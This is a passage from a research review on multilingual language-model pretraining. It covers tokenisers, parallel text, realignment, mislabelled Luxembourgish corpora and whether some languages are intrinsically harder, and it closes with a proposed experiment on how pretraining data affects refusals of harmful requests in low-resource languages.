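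It would also explain why extra vocabulary helped von Rad and colleagues' models, in which each language made up at least half of the training text. A larger vocabulary helps only if the model has enough text to learn it, so a tokeniser can't make up for missing data. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) tests a milder change, a tokeniser designed to treat languages more evenly. Scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error.

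### Adding parallel text during pretraining

Parallel text shows a model directly how two languages correspond, and some of it occurs by chance in ordinary web pages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English plus German, French or Spanish, with and without the 2% of documents that mix two languages. Removing those documents cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The models trained without mixed-language documents still conveyed the gist but lost details, for example by translating "kids" as "family".

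About a seventh of the mixed documents, or some 0.3% of all the text, were parallel. Restoring only these brought the score back to 20.2. Documents that switch between languages without translating anything were five times as common, but restoring them raised the score only to 12.4. Removing mixed documents affected other abilities much less. Scores on questions that span two languages fell by about 10%, and scores on reasoning and understanding changed by at most 4%.

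Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested when a model should see parallel text. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on up to 167 billion tokens. Most of the tokens were English, and up to 4.5 billion were parallel text pairing English with Chinese or Indonesian. The table gives the average BLEU score over the four translation directions, with five examples in the prompt.

| Use of the parallel text | Translation | English common-sense tests |
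|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 50.4% |
| Only the Chinese and Indonesian halves | 4.6 | 51.2% |
| Both halves, but translations not side by side | 5.9 | 50.6% |
| Side by side, at the start of training | 18.0 | 36.5% |
| Side by side, throughout training | 25.3 | 51.3% |
| Side by side, at the end of training | 32.1 | 49.1% |

Each sentence has to appear next to its translation in the training data. The same sentences in shuffled order gave less than a quarter of the benefit. Putting the parallel text at the end of training also gave the best common-sense results in Chinese and Indonesian, with a small loss in English. The 36.5% in the fourth row, where the parallel text came first, probably comes from an early version of the model that had been trained on little ordinary English. The team tested whichever saved version translated best, and later training on mostly English text made the model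 lose its ability to translate.

In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite order. They used English web pages and machine translations of them, so every model read the same kind of material. The only question was whether a page and its translation should appear together or separately. These are the results for English and Swahili after 120 billion tokens:

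| Arrangement | Understanding, English | Understanding, Swahili | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 53.1% | 45.7% | 9.1 |
| Together throughout | 51.1% | 45.0% | 12.3 |
| Together, then separate | 52.5% | 47.7% | 13.2 |
| Separate, then together | 54.2% | 46.0% | 1.5 |

Training on paired pages first and separate pages last gave the best Swahili results and narrowed the gap to English from 7.4 points to 4.8. In the matching experiment with French, this order raised the translation score from 19.3 to 34.0 but raised the understanding score by less than 0.1 points.

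The two papers conflict less than they seem to. After the parallel stage, Qorib and colleagues' model trained on hardly any Chinese or Indonesian, while Huang and colleagues' model continued to train on both of its languages. The second comparison is also flawed, because the two-stage models restarted with a fresh learning-rate schedule, which made each adjustment smaller towards the end, while the one-stage models kept their original schedule. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a model by itself, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the order of the text. Training a model on separate pages in both stages, with the same restart, would have settled this. The translation scores are also erratic. One of the French models scored 0.24 after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion.

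Parallel text can also help a model that has already finished pretraining. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes further pretraining on Southeast Asian languages. When the team replaced the Southeast Asian half of the parallel text with unrelated text in the same languages, translation scores fell from 31.1 to 22.0 from English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English. Two of three tests of understanding and reasoning showed no significant change. In nearly all these experiments, parallel text greatly improved translation but helped much less with anything else that the teams measured.

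### Realignment for languages missing from pretraining

Realignment uses parallel text to train a pretrained model to represent translations similarly. Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking what Matters*, tested it on 65 languages, 29 of them low-resource. They first trained the model to move the average vector of each sentence closer to that of its translation and away from those of other sentences. They then fine-tuned the model on a task in English and tested it on that task in the other languages. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

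Realignment raised scores by up to 10 points in low-resource languages missing from pretraining, but slightly lowered them in larger languages. Using a selection of languages that differ widely in grammar and sounds worked as well as using all 65, so developers don't need parallel text in every language. For one of the two models, the benefit levelled off at about 20 languages. Selections of similar languages did worse, and selections with no Latin-script languages did worst, probably because the English task data is in that script. On ten languages of the Americas that neither pretraining nor realignment had covered, the varied selection did better than the full set.

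These gains count against a strict version of Shen and colleagues' explanation, because later training helped most where pretraining had supplied nothing. But the two models, mBERT and XLM-R, are older and label text rather than write it. Realignment might help a model recognise harmful requests in a language where it struggles to tell them from harmless ones, but it is less likely to teach the model to write refusals in that language.

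### Why reliable parallel text is scarce

Many small languages have large collections of parallel text, but much of that text is mislabelled. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked the Luxembourgish side of four English-Luxembourgish collections.

| Collection | "Luxembourgish" text in another language |
|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 0.8% |
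| NLLB | 21.4% |
| KDE4 | 70.1% |
| CCMatrix | 99.4% |

Even when the sentences were in the right language, many pairs were barely related or unrelated in meaning. Nguyen and colleagues used parallel text from the NLLB collection for every language missing from their main source, so their realignment worked despite some noise of this kind.

A Luxembourgish news publisher offers articles in Luxembourgish, French and English, but automatic tools could not extract parallel text from them. The three versions are on different websites with different layouts, many articles appear in only one or two languages, and journalists adapt the content for each audience. Philippy and colleagues describe an earlier project that solved this by using knowledge of the source. It matched articles by meaning, considering only those published within three days of each other, then matched individual sentences and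 discarded pairs whose lengths differed too much.

People don't have to translate all of the training data. When language models wrote training instructions in Luxembourgish, the instructions were often clumsy or imprecise. The results were better when the model read a Luxembourgish text and wrote the instruction in English, French or German, so that only the answer was in Luxembourgish. Xu and colleagues used the same principle for Romansh.

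Luxembourgish should be an easy case for automatic methods. It has only about 400,000 speakers, but it is close to German, borrows heavily from French, uses the Latin script and has government support. Yoruba and Igbo each have at least 50 times as many speakers but less text in both Wikipedia and Common Crawl. If automatic methods fail in Luxembourgish, they will probably do worse in Yoruba and Igbo.

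### Hard languages or poor design

Some researchers have suspected that certain languages are inherently harder to model, especially those with rich word endings. Each word in these languages comes in many forms, so each form appears less often in the training data. Shani and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 21 languages that seemed to confirm this. Models did worse in languages with more complex word forms, and the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form. A study of 50 languages in the same year found a similar pattern.

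Later researchers pointed to the tokeniser instead. Standard tokenisers often cut words at arbitrary places, so a model may not learn that two words share an ending. Cutting words into meaningful parts reduced the difference between languages. Once researchers also allowed for how much content each model was trained on, complex word forms predicted performance only weakly. Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages mostly come from choices about tokenisers, encoding, data and how many languages share a model, and rarely from the languages themselves.

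Differences in intrinsic difficulty are unlikely to explain why models do worse in some languages than in others. When Longpre and colleagues trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, loss fell at nearly the same rate in all six until the Hindi and Swahili text ran out. Models are also noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in German, although the two languages are closely related.

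The strongest evidence that some languages are harder to model than others is that Arabic and Chinese gain less from English than French does, even with a fair tokeniser. But that concerns the distance between two languages, not the difficulty of either. In von Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model got worse at English when it also learned another language, and nobody takes this as a sign that English is hard.

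Developers can choose a tokeniser, but some of the other causes described as "design choices" are outside their control. They can't obtain ten billion tokens of Kamba, for example. For languages like Kamba, the gap comes mainly from a shortage of text, which isn't a property of the language but can't be fixed by better engineering alone. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they review include few languages with so little text, so intrinsic difficulty is least well tested where the gaps are largest.

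### From small models to frontier models and safety

Training from scratch is expensive, so nearly all of these models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and most teams trained each version only once. Models this small are too weak for some tests, and several of Meister and colleagues' models did little better than guessing on two reasoning benchmarks. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) reports that preliminary training runs in low-resource languages were too noisy to support any conclusion about task performance.

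Results about how languages compete for model capacity are the least likely to apply to frontier models. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow, and they tested models only up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's largest. The older Claude scores in Hindi and Bengali also suggest that large models can handle languages that make up a small share of web text. But making a model larger doesn't increase the amount of text available in a language such as Yoruba.

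The link to safety is indirect because these teams measured prediction, translation, knowledge and reasoning, and none trained a model to refuse harmful requests. Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining among the causes of safety failures in low-resource languages, but the main study they cite for this, by Shen and colleagues, involved no pretraining. A direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in how much Hausa is in their pretraining data, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals in Hausa. Each of Shao and colleagues' models took about 6,100 GPU-hours, so a university group could afford this test.
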